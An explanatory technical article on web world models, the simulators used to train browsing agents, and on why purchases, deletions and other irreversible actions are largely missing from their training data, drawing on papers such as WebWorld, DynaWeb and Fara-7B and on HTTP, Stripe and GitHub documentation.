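# Purchases, deletions and other destructive actions missing from the training data of web world models

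## Web world models and the browsing data they learn from

A web world model is a language model that predicts which page a website will show after a click or a form entry. Developers train it on records of earlier browsing. Agents, which are language models that operate a browser on someone's behalf, can then practise inside it without touching a real site, so people also call it a simulator.

Suppose an agent practising in a web world model opens the settings page of an online shop and clicks "Delete account". There is no real shop behind the page, so the model has to generate what comes next. It could plausibly show a request for the password, a warning about lost order history, a refusal because a parcel is still on its way, or the home page with the user logged out. Real shops differ in how they respond. Recordings of that click on real shops would be the best guide, but the training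 data may contain none.

A destructive action is one that spends money, deletes or alters stored data, or sends something to others, and that cannot simply be undone. Examples include deleting an account and placing an order.

### From recorded pages to predictions

Most text-based simulators read and write a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its visible content and controls, rather than an image of the page. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes this tree as a simplified version of the browser's internal structure for the page. One line might be `[142] button 'Delete account'`, which gives the control's number, type and label. The agent uses the number to act on the control, as in `click('142')`. In the paper's data, a page averages about 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

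A transition is a record of a page, an action taken on it, and the page that followed. A destructive transition is one whose action is destructive. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from one browsing session.

The prediction problem has a compact form in the work of Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, who built the largest of the simulators that write out whole pages. Their model samples the next page from a probability distribution:

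$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, h_t), \qquad h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the page at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent took on it, and $I$ is the instruction the agent is following. The history $h_t$ collects every page and action so far. $P_\theta$ is the language model, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and the dot stands for any page it could write. Training searches for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

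$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log P_\theta(s_1 \mid I, h_0) + \dots + \log P_\theta(s_T \mid I, h_{T-1}) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\tau = (I, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T)$ is one trajectory from it with $T$ transitions, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of trajectories, so the loss is an average over them. The sum includes only recorded transitions. Each one contributes the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the page that actually followed, so a low probability adds a large penalty. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the weights that make the recorded pages most probable.

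Some systems predict less than a full page. Nearly everything on a page stays the same after most clicks, so Chae and colleagues trained their model to describe only the differences, in plain sentences. They compared the two approaches on 200 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of replica websites (working copies or imitations whose databases researchers can reset after each session). Agents succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks when the model described the differences and on 14.5% when it wrote out whole pages.

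### Practising and looking ahead

Simulators have two main uses. The first is to generate practice sessions. Xiao and colleagues had an agent work through tasks inside WebWorld, kept 8,000 sessions, and trained other agents to imitate them. After this training, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 20.7% of WebArena tasks, up from 9.8%.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) uses the practice sessions for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Its simulator is an open-weight model, GPT-oss-120b, further trained on transitions from NNetNav, an existing collection of browsing sessions. Given a page and an action, the simulator first describes what will change and then applies that description to the current accessibility tree. Each practice session starts at a page picked at random from a recorded session. The agent chooses an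 action and the simulator writes the next page, for at most five steps, because the simulator's mistakes accumulate in longer sessions. A model then judges whether the agent finished its task, and training reinforces the choices that led to success.

Agents trained only on simulated experience tended to do worse than agents trained to imitate recorded sessions, so Ding and colleagues replaced half of the simulated sessions with real recordings. The agent trained on this mixture scored 31.0% on WebArena, compared with 26.7% for the best competing method they tested.

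The second use is looking ahead before acting on a real site. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system in which the agent proposes a few candidate actions and the simulator describes what each would do. Another model scores each description as task complete, on track or wrong, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. With GPT-4o as the simulator, success on 100 tasks on live public websites rose from 26% to 37%. The gains from WebWorld were smaller, at best from 64.3% to 67.5% on a set of miniature test pages, so Xiao and colleagues suggested that simulators are more useful as a source of training data than for looking ahead.

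*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), from October, prompts a model to forecast the rest of a session from the action an agent is about to take. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), from September, addresses a weakness of the usual recordings, which show only the outcomes of the actions the agent took. If the agent clicked "Change language" on a settings page, the recording doesn't show what "Delete account" would have done. The paper merges pages that recur across many WebArena sessions, which gives 7,730 decision points with the outcomes of two or more different actions. This method can include the outcome of an action only if at least one session took it.

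If a world model wrongly predicts what happens after a click on "Delete account", an agent trained on that prediction learns a false consequence and carries it into later work, while an agent that uses it to plan may click the real button.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that a simulated practice environment need not be a perfect copy of the real site, so long as its transitions are varied, informative and causally sensible. They support this with a bound on how far an agent's results in the simulator can differ from its results on the real site. The bound depends on the simulator's worst one-step error over all pages and actions, so one badly mispredicted action, such as a deletion that nobody recorded, can make it too loose to guarantee anything, however good the other predictions are. Agents still improved in their experiments,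 so the argument may well hold for ordinary browsing, but the bound does not establish it for rare actions.

### What WebWorld learned from

WebWorld's training set is the best documented of the large ones. Xiao and colleagues collected browsing sessions in three ways. First, crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) went to sites listed in two large text collections, the English FineWeb and the Chinese CCI 3.0, and tried random clicks, form entries and menu choices for 3 to 10 steps. Second, language-model agents set their own goals and explored sites for up to 30 steps. Third, agents carried out tasks written by another model, and the team kept only the successful sessions. The team also added published datasets of agent sessions, copies of sessions in other formats such as HTML, and a large amount of chat, question-answering and description data, partly to preserve the model's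 general abilities.

| Part of the training data | Items | Share of items | Size (GB) | Share of size | Marked as real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crawling | 293,511 | 27.7% | 22.0 | 43.2% | yes |
| Autonomous exploration | 38,356 | 3.6% | 10.4 | 20.4% | yes |
| Task-driven sessions | 94,001 | 8.9% | 8.2 | 16.1% | no |
| Reused open datasets | 37,568 | 3.5% | 0.7 | 1.4% | yes |
| Other page formats | 47,855 | 4.5% | 4.0 | 7.9% | yes |
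| Chat, question-answering, descriptions | 547,758 | 51.7% | 5.6 | 11.0% | no |

The total comes to 1.06 million items. In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues call these "real-world trajectories" and give the three collection methods shares of 43.3%, 20.4% and 16.1%. Allowing for rounding, those percentages match the volume of data but not the number of items. More than half of the items are chat, question-answering and descriptions, and autonomous exploration supplies fewer than one in 25.

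Volume probably better reflects the weight each part of the data carries in training, because the training loss adds up over tokens. Session counts are the better guide to how many times a purchase or deletion could have turned up. The two measures can differ widely. For example, Chinese sites account for a fifth of the random-crawl sessions but four fifths of their volume.

It is unclear whether the task-driven sessions took place on live websites. According to the paper's text, agents carried out the tasks on the corresponding websites, but its data table lists the source as synthetic benchmarks and marks the set as not real-world. Perhaps only the tasks were synthetic, or perhaps the sites were test copies as well. This matters because one of the sample tasks is "book a flight". A session on a test copy could include a completed booking, while a session on an airline's live site might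 have been counted as successful before the payment page.

The published statistics do not show how many transitions are destructive. Xiao and colleagues sort actions by type, and 77.29% are clicks, 10.06% are jumps to a web address and 5.12% fill in a field. A click on "Next page" is therefore counted in the same category as a click on "Place order". The team added a list of busy sites, including shops and social media, where purchases and posts are probably common, but that list produced only 1,882 sessions. Shops are presumably among the FineWeb and CCI sites too.

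### Sandboxes and the open web

Earlier simulators learned from far fewer sites, nearly all of them sandboxes (closed test environments where actions have no outside effects). Chae and colleagues used a language model to write 870 instructions, had an agent attempt them in WebArena, and kept about 14,000 transitions. For a second benchmark, they trained on existing recordings from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks demonstrated by people on 137 websites. For *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) explored WebArena at random. Chen and colleagues' DreamGym learned from 4,800 WebArena trajectories, 3,600 from a mock shop called WebShop, and others from a text game about household chores.

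WebArena offers only a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a content manager and a map, and a model that has seen one shop's menus has little basis for predicting another's. This is Xiao and colleagues' main argument for training on the open web. They present WebWorld as the first open-web simulator trained at scale, but Gu and colleagues had already trained Dreamer-7B on 3.1 million interactions from random walks across live sites, covering about 1.2 million web addresses. However, Dreamer-7B looks at a screenshot and writes a short description of the change, whereas WebWorld writes the entire next page and keeps track of up to 30 steps of history.

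Ding and colleagues trained two separate simulators for DynaWeb, one on NNetNav's sessions from live sites and the other on its sessions from WebArena.

Destructive actions can be recorded safely in a sandbox. WebShop's tasks end in a purchase, and WebArena's include posting to the forum, but nobody loses money or reads the post, and a reset undoes both. The small, narrow sandbox datasets can therefore routinely include destructive transitions, while a much larger open-web dataset may contain hardly any. This is an inference from how the environments work, since none of these papers counts such transitions. If it is right, the move to the open web increased the variety of pages but somewhat reduced the variety of consequences.

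Researchers want web simulators partly because some actions on live sites can't be undone, and these are the actions missing from the training data. Chae and colleagues open with an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Gu and colleagues note that an agent can't take back submitting an order or creating an account, which rules out search that tries an action and then undoes it. Ding and colleagues warn of unintended purchases and account changes during training on live sites, Chen and colleagues mention deleting an item on a real website, and Xiao and colleagues cite transactions and sensitive forms. Gao and colleagues instead cite unstable websites and the price of model calls, and mention irreversible errors only when describing earlier systems.

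Gathering the data carries the same danger, because a program has to place an order to record what a live shop shows after "Place order" is clicked. Most of the prompts given to WebWorld's exploring agents prohibited payments.

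## What a website does when an order is placed or an account deleted

Suppose a customer wants to buy a desk lamp from an online shop that has one left in stock. When the customer clicks "Add to cart", the shop's server records the lamp, the quantity and any discount. The customer then enters an address, which the server uses to calculate delivery and tax. The customer can still leave at this point, and only an abandoned cart will remain.

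Many shops pass card details to a payment company such as Stripe, which keeps a record of each payment and its progress. Stripe's *How Payment Intents and Setup Intents work* advises shops to create this record as soon as they know the amount, so it can exist before the customer has typed a card number.

The purchase depends on the commit request, the message from browser to server that makes an action take effect. Clicking "Place order" normally sends it, but if the postcode is missing, code in the page may show an error and send nothing. When the request arrives, the server typically checks that the customer is still logged in, the form is complete, the lamp is still available and the price hasn't changed. It also sends the card charge to the payment company. If the checks pass and the payment succeeds, the server stores the order and the customer sees a confirmation page with an order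 number.

Most of what the purchase changed doesn't appear on that page. It altered several parts of the server state, which is everything the website has stored, such as orders, accounts and messages. The stock count has gone from one to zero, so other customers now find the lamp sold out. The order history has a new entry, which the customer sees only by opening the history. The customer also receives a confirmation email, outside the website.

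The money may also move after the order is placed. A shop can reserve it on the customer's card and collect it later, and Stripe's *Error codes* includes a code for a reservation that expired before the shop collected the money. With bank debits, the shop may not know for several days whether the payment worked.

### Possible outcomes of "Place order"

The click can lead to pages other than a confirmation. How a shop handles stock, prices and login sessions depends on its software, so the table's rows on these describe common behaviour. The payment rows are based on Stripe's documentation.

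| Outcome | What the customer typically sees next | What has changed on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Confirmation page with an order number | A new order, lower stock, a charge or reservation on the card |
| Invalid field | The same form with an error message | Usually nothing |
| Declined card | The payment form, with a request to try again or pay another way | A failed attempt in the payment record |
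| Item sold out | The cart, with the item marked unavailable | No order |
| Price changed | The cart, with a new total to confirm | An updated cart, no order |
| Session expired | The login page | No order, and perhaps an empty cart |
| Identity check | A request to confirm the payment with the bank | A payment that waits for the customer |
| Duplicate order | The first confirmation again, an error, or a second confirmation | One order or two |

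Stripe lists 50 codes for declined cards alone, and the right next step varies. A customer whose card has insufficient funds needs another way to pay, one who mistyped the security code can correct it, and one whose bank was unreachable can try again. The page doesn't always show which case applies. If a card has been reported lost or stolen, or Stripe suspects fraud, Stripe tells shops to display the same message as for an unexplained decline. A simulator trained on such pages could learn the message without learning whether a second attempt would work.

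People who build online shops can trigger many of these outcomes on purpose. Stripe's *Testing* lists fake card numbers for use in a sandbox. One ending in 9995 is declined for insufficient funds, and one ending in 0259 produces a payment that succeeds and then becomes a fraud dispute. These numbers are of little use to a crawler on somebody else's live shop, where they are all declined.

An identity check may be the normal next page for a European customer, because European rules in force since September 2019 require two-factor authentication for many online payments. It isn't an error, but the payment waits until the customer responds, and the order can still fail.

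### Safe and idempotent requests

Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, and every HTTP request includes a method that indicates its purpose. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, but orders are usually placed with POST, an unsafe method that submits data for processing.

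A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. Let $z$ be the server state before a request and $f(z)$ the state that the request is meant to produce. Then:

$$\text{safe: } f(z) = z \qquad\qquad \text{idempotent: } f(f(z)) = f(z)$$

Every safe method is therefore idempotent. The official list of methods, IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), classes PUT (replace what is stored at an address) and DELETE as idempotent but unsafe, and POST as neither safe nor idempotent. Idempotence concerns only the server's data, so the replies to repeated requests can differ. If a user deletes a photo twice, the second request changes nothing, but it may return a "not found" page where the first returned a confirmation.

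The standard distinguishes safe methods from others partly so that crawlers can follow links without causing harm. A recorder could use the method to block commit requests, but the method doesn't always show what a request does. Some sites put actions into ordinary web addresses, such as `page?do=delete`, so that just fetching the address deletes something. Fielding tells site owners to disable such actions for safe methods, but some may not have done so.

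Many POST requests destroy nothing. Adding a lamp to a cart usually sends one, and a search form may use POST to keep private search terms out of the web address. The accessibility tree doesn't help distinguish these from destructive requests, since it gives a button's label and type but not the request the button will send.

A recording can also omit the request that commits the action. After a successful POST, a server may redirect the browser to a confirmation page, which the browser fetches with a GET. A recorder that saves only pages and clicks will store that page as the result of "Place order", although it is the response to the GET, which only reads data.

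Because POST isn't idempotent, repeating an order is risky. If the connection drops before the confirmation page arrives, the customer can't tell whether the shop received the order, and a second click may create another one. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a safeguard in which the shop's software attaches a unique key to the payment request. If a request with the same key arrives again, Stripe returns its saved reply to the first one, even if that reply was an error. In the older version of Stripe's interface, keys can expire after 24 hours, and the same request then counts as new.

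The idempotency key doesn't prevent a second payment if the shop's page generates a new key for every click. That payment may still fail, since Stripe has a decline code for a payment with the same card and amount as a very recent one. The same click on the same-looking page can therefore lead to the original confirmation, a decline or, if the shop has more stock, an order for a second lamp.

### Deleting a repository or an account

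A server can accept a deletion without erasing any data. HTTP's DELETE method is a request to stop serving an item at its address, and the site decides what happens to the underlying data. The server can also reply that it has accepted the request but not yet carried it out. Relatively few sites accept the method at all, according to Fielding, so a "Delete" button may well send a POST request instead.

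On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, deleting a repository (a project's files and their history) involves two buttons with the same label. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner first clicks "Delete this repository" on the settings page, which opens a dialog. The owner then confirms the intention, acknowledges the warnings, types the repository's name and clicks a final button, also labelled "Delete this repository", which deletes the repository. If a recording agent always stops before the final click, its data will show only the harmless result of clicking a button with that label.

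Owners can restore a deleted repository within 90 days, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, although the option can take up to an hour to appear. Files attached to releases and team permissions aren't restored, and issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests, return without their labels. Owners also can't restore a repository themselves while it is still linked to forks (copies that people have made to work on). According to an older edition of the same page, written for companies that run GitHub on their own servers, the system permanently erases the repository after 90 days unless a legal hold applies.

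A deletion can also remove things that depended on the deleted item, including other people's work. Deleting a private repository deletes all its forks, while deleting a public one leaves its forks in place. A simulator trained only on public repositories would have no basis for predicting that a private repository's forks are deleted with it.

Deleting a whole GitHub account also deletes its repositories, forks of private repositories, wikis, issues, proposed code changes and hosted websites, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. Billing ends immediately, and after 90 days anyone can take the username. In 2021, comments in other people's repositories stayed in place under a placeholder user called Ghost, according to GitHub's *Deleting your user account*. A user who is the only owner of an organization on GitHub can't delete their account until they have transferred or deleted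 that organization.

GitHub has no 90-day grace period for the contents of a deleted account, and its *Deleting your personal account* warns that GitHub can't restore them. Google may let people recover a recently deleted account and its data, but it doesn't promise a fixed period. A button labeled "Delete account" doesn't show which policy applies.

### What a pair of pages leaves out

The problem starts with actions much milder than a purchase. After a click on "Add to cart", as Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWebWorld*, point out, the page may change, but someone recording the session can't directly check whether the cart now holds the right item, quantity and discount. They therefore separate what an agent observes from the site's internal state, and they build artificial websites whose internal state they can read. With $s_t$ for the page and $a_t$ for the action, as before,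 and $z_t$ for the internal state, the distinction is:

$$s_t = O(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = T(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the rule by which the site updates its data, and $O$ turns the data into a page. A recorded transition contains $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, but not the internal states $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, and different internal states can produce the same page. For example, two customers may both have the last lamp on their checkout page. The first to click sees a confirmation and the other sees an apology, even though their pages and clicks can look the same. Even a perfect model of the visible page could only give each outcome a probability.

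Real sites are also more complicated than this formula, because their internal state changes between one customer's clicks as other people buy things, sellers change prices and login sessions expire.

Giving the model the whole session so far, as WebWorld does, helps with anything the session has already shown. A model that has read the cart page can put the right lamp on the confirmation page and empty the cart afterwards. But it can't recover a stock count that no page displayed, or learn effects that come after the recording ends, such as the outcome of a bank debit days later. Refunds on live payments can also appear to succeed at first and later fail. Access to stored data helps only if one checks the right record. Stripe's *Payment status updates* explains that a payment stays marked "succeeded" after a refund or dispute, which Stripe records on the associated charge instead.

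How much of this a simulator needs depends on its use. DynaWeb's practice sessions are too short for an agent to reach a refund that fails a week later, but an agent could easily place an order and then open the order history. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict single steps from simulators that chain many steps while respecting the rules of their domain. In a shop, one such rule is that the order history includes successful orders but not declined ones. A convincing confirmation page is no evidence that the model will follow this rule.

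The table below gives the immediate result of several actions, what happens later, and the ways to reverse them. The pages given as immediate results are typical examples.

| Action | Immediate page | Later effect | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order paid by card | Confirmation with an order number | Lower stock, an email, sometimes a delayed charge | Cancellation before the payment goes through, otherwise a refund |
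| Order paid by bank debit | Confirmation with the payment pending | Payment succeeds or fails, sometimes days later | Cancellation within a limited time for some types of debit, otherwise a refund |
| Refund of a card payment | Refund marked as pending or successful | The refund may still fail | The shop can cancel it for a short time |
| Deletion of a GitHub repository | A page without the repository | Forks of a private repository disappear too | Often restorable within 90 days, but incompletely |
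| Deletion of a GitHub account | A logged-out page | The username becomes available to others after 90 days | None for the account's contents |

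## How data collection leaves purchases, deletions and payments out

Most teams that gather browsing data on live sites take care not to buy or delete anything. A destructive transition reaches the training set only if the team's rules allow the action, the program gets as far as taking it, and the record survives cleaning. Suppose that $N$ sessions could have included a certain action, such as placing an order. The number of records of that action in the training set is then

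$$n = N \cdot p_{\text{allowed}} \cdot p_{\text{reached}} \cdot p_{\text{kept}}$$

Here $p_{\text{allowed}}$ is the share of those sessions in which the rules permit the action, $p_{\text{reached}}$ is the share of the permitted sessions in which the program takes it, and $p_{\text{kept}}$ is the share of the resulting records that the team keeps. The shares multiply, so lifting a ban on payments achieves little if the program never reaches a checkout. Their values are unknown, but teams' published rules and filters give a rough idea of each.

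### The prompts behind WebWorld

Xiao and colleagues printed the four prompts that steered WebWorld's exploring agents on live sites.

| Prompt | What the agent should do | Printed restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proposed task | Think of a goal that a real user might have and pursue it | No high-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, such as payments |
| Composite interaction | Carry out a task that combines typing, selecting and clicking | No payments, real personal information or high-risk privacy actions |
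| Curiosity | See as much of the site as possible | No destructive actions, and no submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering or logging in |
| Long-horizon dependency | Create sequences in which later pages depend on earlier actions | None |

The self-proposed and composite prompts mention payments but not deletions or posts. An agent given these prompts has to classify whether deleting a saved address or posting a comment is "high-risk", and different models may well classify these actions differently.

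The curiosity prompt is much stricter and rules out even harmless forms, although it also encourages the agent to use a site's search box, which is a form on many sites. The ban on registering and logging in probably excludes more data than the ban on deleting, because an agent without an account can't see the settings page with the "Delete account" button.

The long-horizon prompt is the closest to a request for destructive transitions. It instructs the agent to prefer actions that change something on the page, and it rates filling in a three-step form as worth far more than clicking on three news headlines. Its shopping example is to choose size M and blue, then add the item to the cart. An example in the composite prompt also ends at the cart. Language models tend to follow the examples in their prompts, so many of the shopping sessions probably end there too. The long-horizon prompt also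 tells the agent to undo its latest action at a dead end, but an order can't be undone the way a search filter can.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many sessions each prompt produced. If the sessions were split evenly, about 9,600 of the 38,356 exploration sessions would have run without a printed ban. The bans are also only instructions, and the paper describes no software that blocked commit requests, so an agent that misread a page or ignored its prompt could still have paid for or deleted something.

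It is less clear whether the team banned payments in the sessions where agents carried out tasks written by another model. The paper includes a general prompt for an agent with a given task, which does not ban payments, but it is unclear whether the team used that prompt to collect these sessions.

### Rules in other collections

For *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) gathered 94,000 successful sessions from popular live websites. Their agents proposed only tasks that need no login, and had to stop when a page asked for a login or card details. A session could still count as a completed purchase. A language model compared each session with its task, with instructions to accept the task as done "except for the final login and payment steps". An item in the cart or a view of the checkout page was enough.

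The task descriptions in this dataset are therefore a poor guide to what happened in the sessions. A model wrote the final descriptions after the sessions had ended, following instructions to use verbs such as "buy" and "book" and preferably to describe a transaction. One published example describes buying a three-seat sofa from IKEA, but the agent did not complete that purchase if it followed its rules. A search of the descriptions would find many purchases, although the sessions probably contain almost none.

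Explorer's agents may still have made some smaller commitments, because the software pressed Enter by default after every text entry, which submits the form on many pages. An agent that typed an invented email address into a newsletter box may have signed that address up.

Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, restricted which tasks were assigned rather than which clicks were allowed. They gave a language model a million websites and told it to propose a task for each that would not "modify the state of the web" or require a login or a new account, and to skip sites that need an account, such as social media. The model rejected 85% of the sites, but these included harmful sites and addresses meant for machines, so the share rejected because of logins is unknown.

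A typical remaining task is to compare the prices of two Nikon cameras. Taken literally, this rule excludes even adding a camera to the cart, since that changes the shop's data. The agents could use a complete browser-control library, so they could still click a destructive button by accident, but none of their tasks gave them a reason to click one.

Bans also exist on replica sites, where no outsider could be harmed. In *SynWeaver*, Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) let their crawler fill in and submit forms on WebArena's replica sites, but had it skip logout and account-deletion controls, mainly because these would end the session and interrupt the crawl. A replica removes the ethical reason for such a ban, but the practical reason remains unless the crawler can log in again or reset the site.

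This crawler may also miss deletions because, to save time, it ignores any control with the same type, name, accessibility label and text as one it has already used. That is sensible for menus, but a site may put the plain label "Delete" on a photo, a comment and a saved address, and the crawler might then try only one of them. On GitHub's pages, it might click the first "Delete this repository" button and skip the second. It also avoids submitting a form at the same position in a page as one it has already submitted, so a checkout form would yield only one of its possible outcomes, perhaps an invalid postcode.

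The gap matters for simulation because Wang and colleagues used part of this data to teach a model how a page changes after an action, which is close to what a simulator does. But they wanted the model to propose realistic tasks and did not use it as a practice environment.

NNetNav supplied the sessions for DynaWeb's simulators, from both live sites and WebArena. Pahuja and colleagues describe NNetNav as exploring WebArena's sandbox. If the agents on live sites had no ban on destructive actions like the one in WebWorld's prompts, the training data for DynaWeb's live-site simulator may include a few destructive transitions.

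### Fara-7B and the critical point

Microsoft's Fara-7B is a small agent that operates a browser from screenshots. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained it on 145,603 sessions from live websites, with about a million steps in total. The data trained an agent rather than a simulator, but their paper, *Fara-7B*, describes in unusual detail how a large collection effort stops before destructive actions.

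The team defines a critical point as any binding transaction or agreement that would need the user's permission to do one of the following:

- use personal or sensitive information, such as a name, email address, login or card number, to complete a transaction
- communicate in a way that people would normally do themselves, such as emailing someone or applying for a job
- do something that is difficult to reverse.

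For a flight booking, the critical point comes when the agent has found the flight but has not yet bought anything.

Two language-model agents produced most of each session. The WebSurfer operated the browser, and the Orchestrator planned the work. After each action, the Orchestrator looked at the full list of actions and the last two screenshots. It then recorded whether the session was at a critical point, whether the task was complete, whether the last action had worked, whether the WebSurfer was stuck in a loop, and what the WebSurfer should do next.

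At a critical point, the WebSurfer had to stop, even if the task was incomplete and it would otherwise have continued. The software enforced this by disabling all its other actions, so the WebSurfer had to work out and write down why it couldn't go on. Awadallah and colleagues preferred this to inserting a stop automatically because the written reasons became training data and helped Fara-7B recognize new critical points.

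The definition covers names and email addresses, so a session can stop well before payment. A session that stops there lacks the order confirmation and may also lack a rejected postcode, the delivery charge or a declined card. The paper's breakdown of selected task types includes about 17,600 training sessions about shopping, flights, hotels and restaurants, roughly 12% of the total. Each should end before the purchase or booking.

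Awadallah and colleagues say that they have no training data on behaviour beyond critical points, and that Fara-7B may therefore not behave as expected there. Stopping at a critical point is at least useful for an agent to learn, since most people would want it to ask before it pays. A simulator would learn nothing comparable from the same session, because the recording would include a page with a "Place order" button but not the page that follows it.

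The team's user simulator seems inconsistent with this account. It is a language model that simulates the customer, not web pages. When a session stops at a critical point, the user simulator can approve the action or supply personal details, and the agent can then resume. If it does, the data should include some of what happens after that point.

Most likely, "crossing" a critical point means acting without confirmation, and the simulated user's reply counts as confirmation. A resumed session might then fill in a delivery address and stop again before paying. Awadallah and colleagues extended only a small fraction of their sessions with further turns from the user simulator, and some of these turns set a new task after the old one was complete. "No data" may therefore be slightly too strong, but the amount must be small. Their description does not make clear whether any resumed session placed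 a real order. Microsoft used replica websites for a later version, Fara-1.5.

### How far a crawler gets

The largest group of WebWorld's browsing sessions came from random crawling, for which Xiao and colleagues report no ban on purchases, deletions or payments. The crawler's random actions included filling in forms, so in principle it could have placed an order.

In practice, the crawler had 3 to 10 steps per site. A first-time customer might have to open a product, choose a size, add the item to the cart and go to the checkout, then fill in an email address, name, street, town, postcode, card number, expiry date and security code, and click "Place order". Each field takes a separate action in WebWorld's format, so this purchase would take 13 steps, and even a crawler that chose every action correctly would run out of steps before placing the order.

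A random crawler would rarely get to the checkout in the first place. Explorer's screenshots show about 46 page elements on average. If a crawler chooses evenly among 46 controls on each page, the chance that its next three clicks are "Add to cart", "View cart" and "Checkout" is

$$\left(\frac{1}{46}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{97{,}000}$$

This is only an illustration. Several buttons may lead to the same place, and a ten-step session gives the crawler more than one chance to reach it. But the crawler would still have to complete the order form, and nothing in the paper suggests that it had a valid card, a filled cart or an account.

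Deletion also requires the visitor to have something to delete, and a new, anonymous visitor has no account, orders, messages or repositories. Xiao and colleagues state that their data come exclusively from publicly accessible pages, which rules out most account settings and order histories. The simulator therefore lacks the pages that lead up to a deletion as well as those that follow it.

Contact forms are easier to reach than purchases or deletions because they need no login and take only four steps: entering a name, an email address and a message, then clicking "Send". Some of WebWorld's random sessions probably sent messages to strangers, or would have if the sites had accepted the random entries. Sending a message counts as a destructive action, but it teaches a model little about declined cards or deleted repositories.

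More capable agents get further, but with difficulty. The figures below, from Fara-7B's collection system, show how much harder commercial tasks are than casual exploration. The average length is for successful sessions.

| Type of task | Average actions | Stopped by an error | Judged successful | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring sites from ClueWeb22, a public web collection | 5.1 | 54% | 43% | 80,800 |
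| Shopping for one item | 10.2 | 75% | 9% | 3,600 |
| Flights | 21.3 | 84% | 3% | 1,700 |
| Restaurant reservations and orders | 23.0 | 63% | 31% | 4,400 |
| Hotels | 28.2 | 79% | 13% | 3,600 |
| Shopping for 3 to 7 items | 50.6 | 64% | 21% | 1,700 |

All of these sessions should stop before the purchase or booking, so complete ones would be even longer. Some of the difficulty was technical, since the success rate for shopping rose from 9% to 35% with Browserbase, a commercial service for running browsers. WebWorld's exploring agents had at most 30 steps, which might be enough for a single item but often not for a hotel or a list of groceries. The comparison is rough because the two systems divide browsing into actions differently.

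Many crawlers also respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the addresses that automated visitors should leave alone. A shop's file might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout
Disallow: /account
```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to all crawlers, and each `Disallow` line covers every address that begins with the path it lists. If several rules match an address, the longest one applies. A crawler that follows this file can read the product pages but not the checkout or the account settings. Shops often exclude such pages because they are of no use to a search engine.

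de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, met such a case when they tested how well merchants' websites serve AI agents. One merchant sold a subscription with a piece of hardware, and its robots.txt closed the whole order process to crawlers. No page outside that process gave the price of the hardware, the shipping cost or the tax. A simulator trained on the permitted pages would have to invent all three.

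WebWorld's crawler respected robots.txt, according to Xiao and colleagues, but they don't say whether it checked only the address where it started or every page it reached by clicking. *AutoGUI* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relied on robots.txt indirectly. Its crawler, which also acted at random and for at most 10 steps, took its starting pages from the index of Common Crawl, a public archive whose own crawler respects robots.txt. A page's presence in the archive shows only that a crawler was allowed to fetch the page itself, so AutoGUI's crawler could in principle have clicked a button that led to an excluded checkout.

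Some sites block automated visitors. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 sites of merchants that two payment companies name as clients, using two programs that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither program could read even the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, although the travel group had only 35 sites. Many online purchases happen on retail and travel sites, so blocking disproportionately removes sites where purchases could be recorded. The figures may overstate how often sites block crawlers that don't identify themselves as automated, and all the visits came from a single location in Canada.

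WebWorld's losses are harder to interpret. Only 15.7% of its original web addresses passed a check for whether the site was reachable. Many of the others were probably dead links, but Xiao and colleagues don't separate these from sites that refused the crawler.

### What cleaning removes

After collection, Xiao and colleagues deleted every transition in which the page did not visibly change, because slow connections and failed page loads produce such records. The filter makes sense for ordinary browsing, since a model trained on those records might predict that working links do nothing.

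However, the filter can't distinguish a broken link from a refused action. Suppose a customer clicks "Place order" without ticking the box that accepts the terms, and the shop's page does nothing. The server state stays the same, and the filter removes the record because the pages before and after the click are identical. It also removes actions that changed the server state but not the page, such as saving a setting or sending a message when the page shows no confirmation. This is an inference from the published rule, since nobody has reported how many such cases the filter caught. The filter should keep refusals that produce a visible error message.

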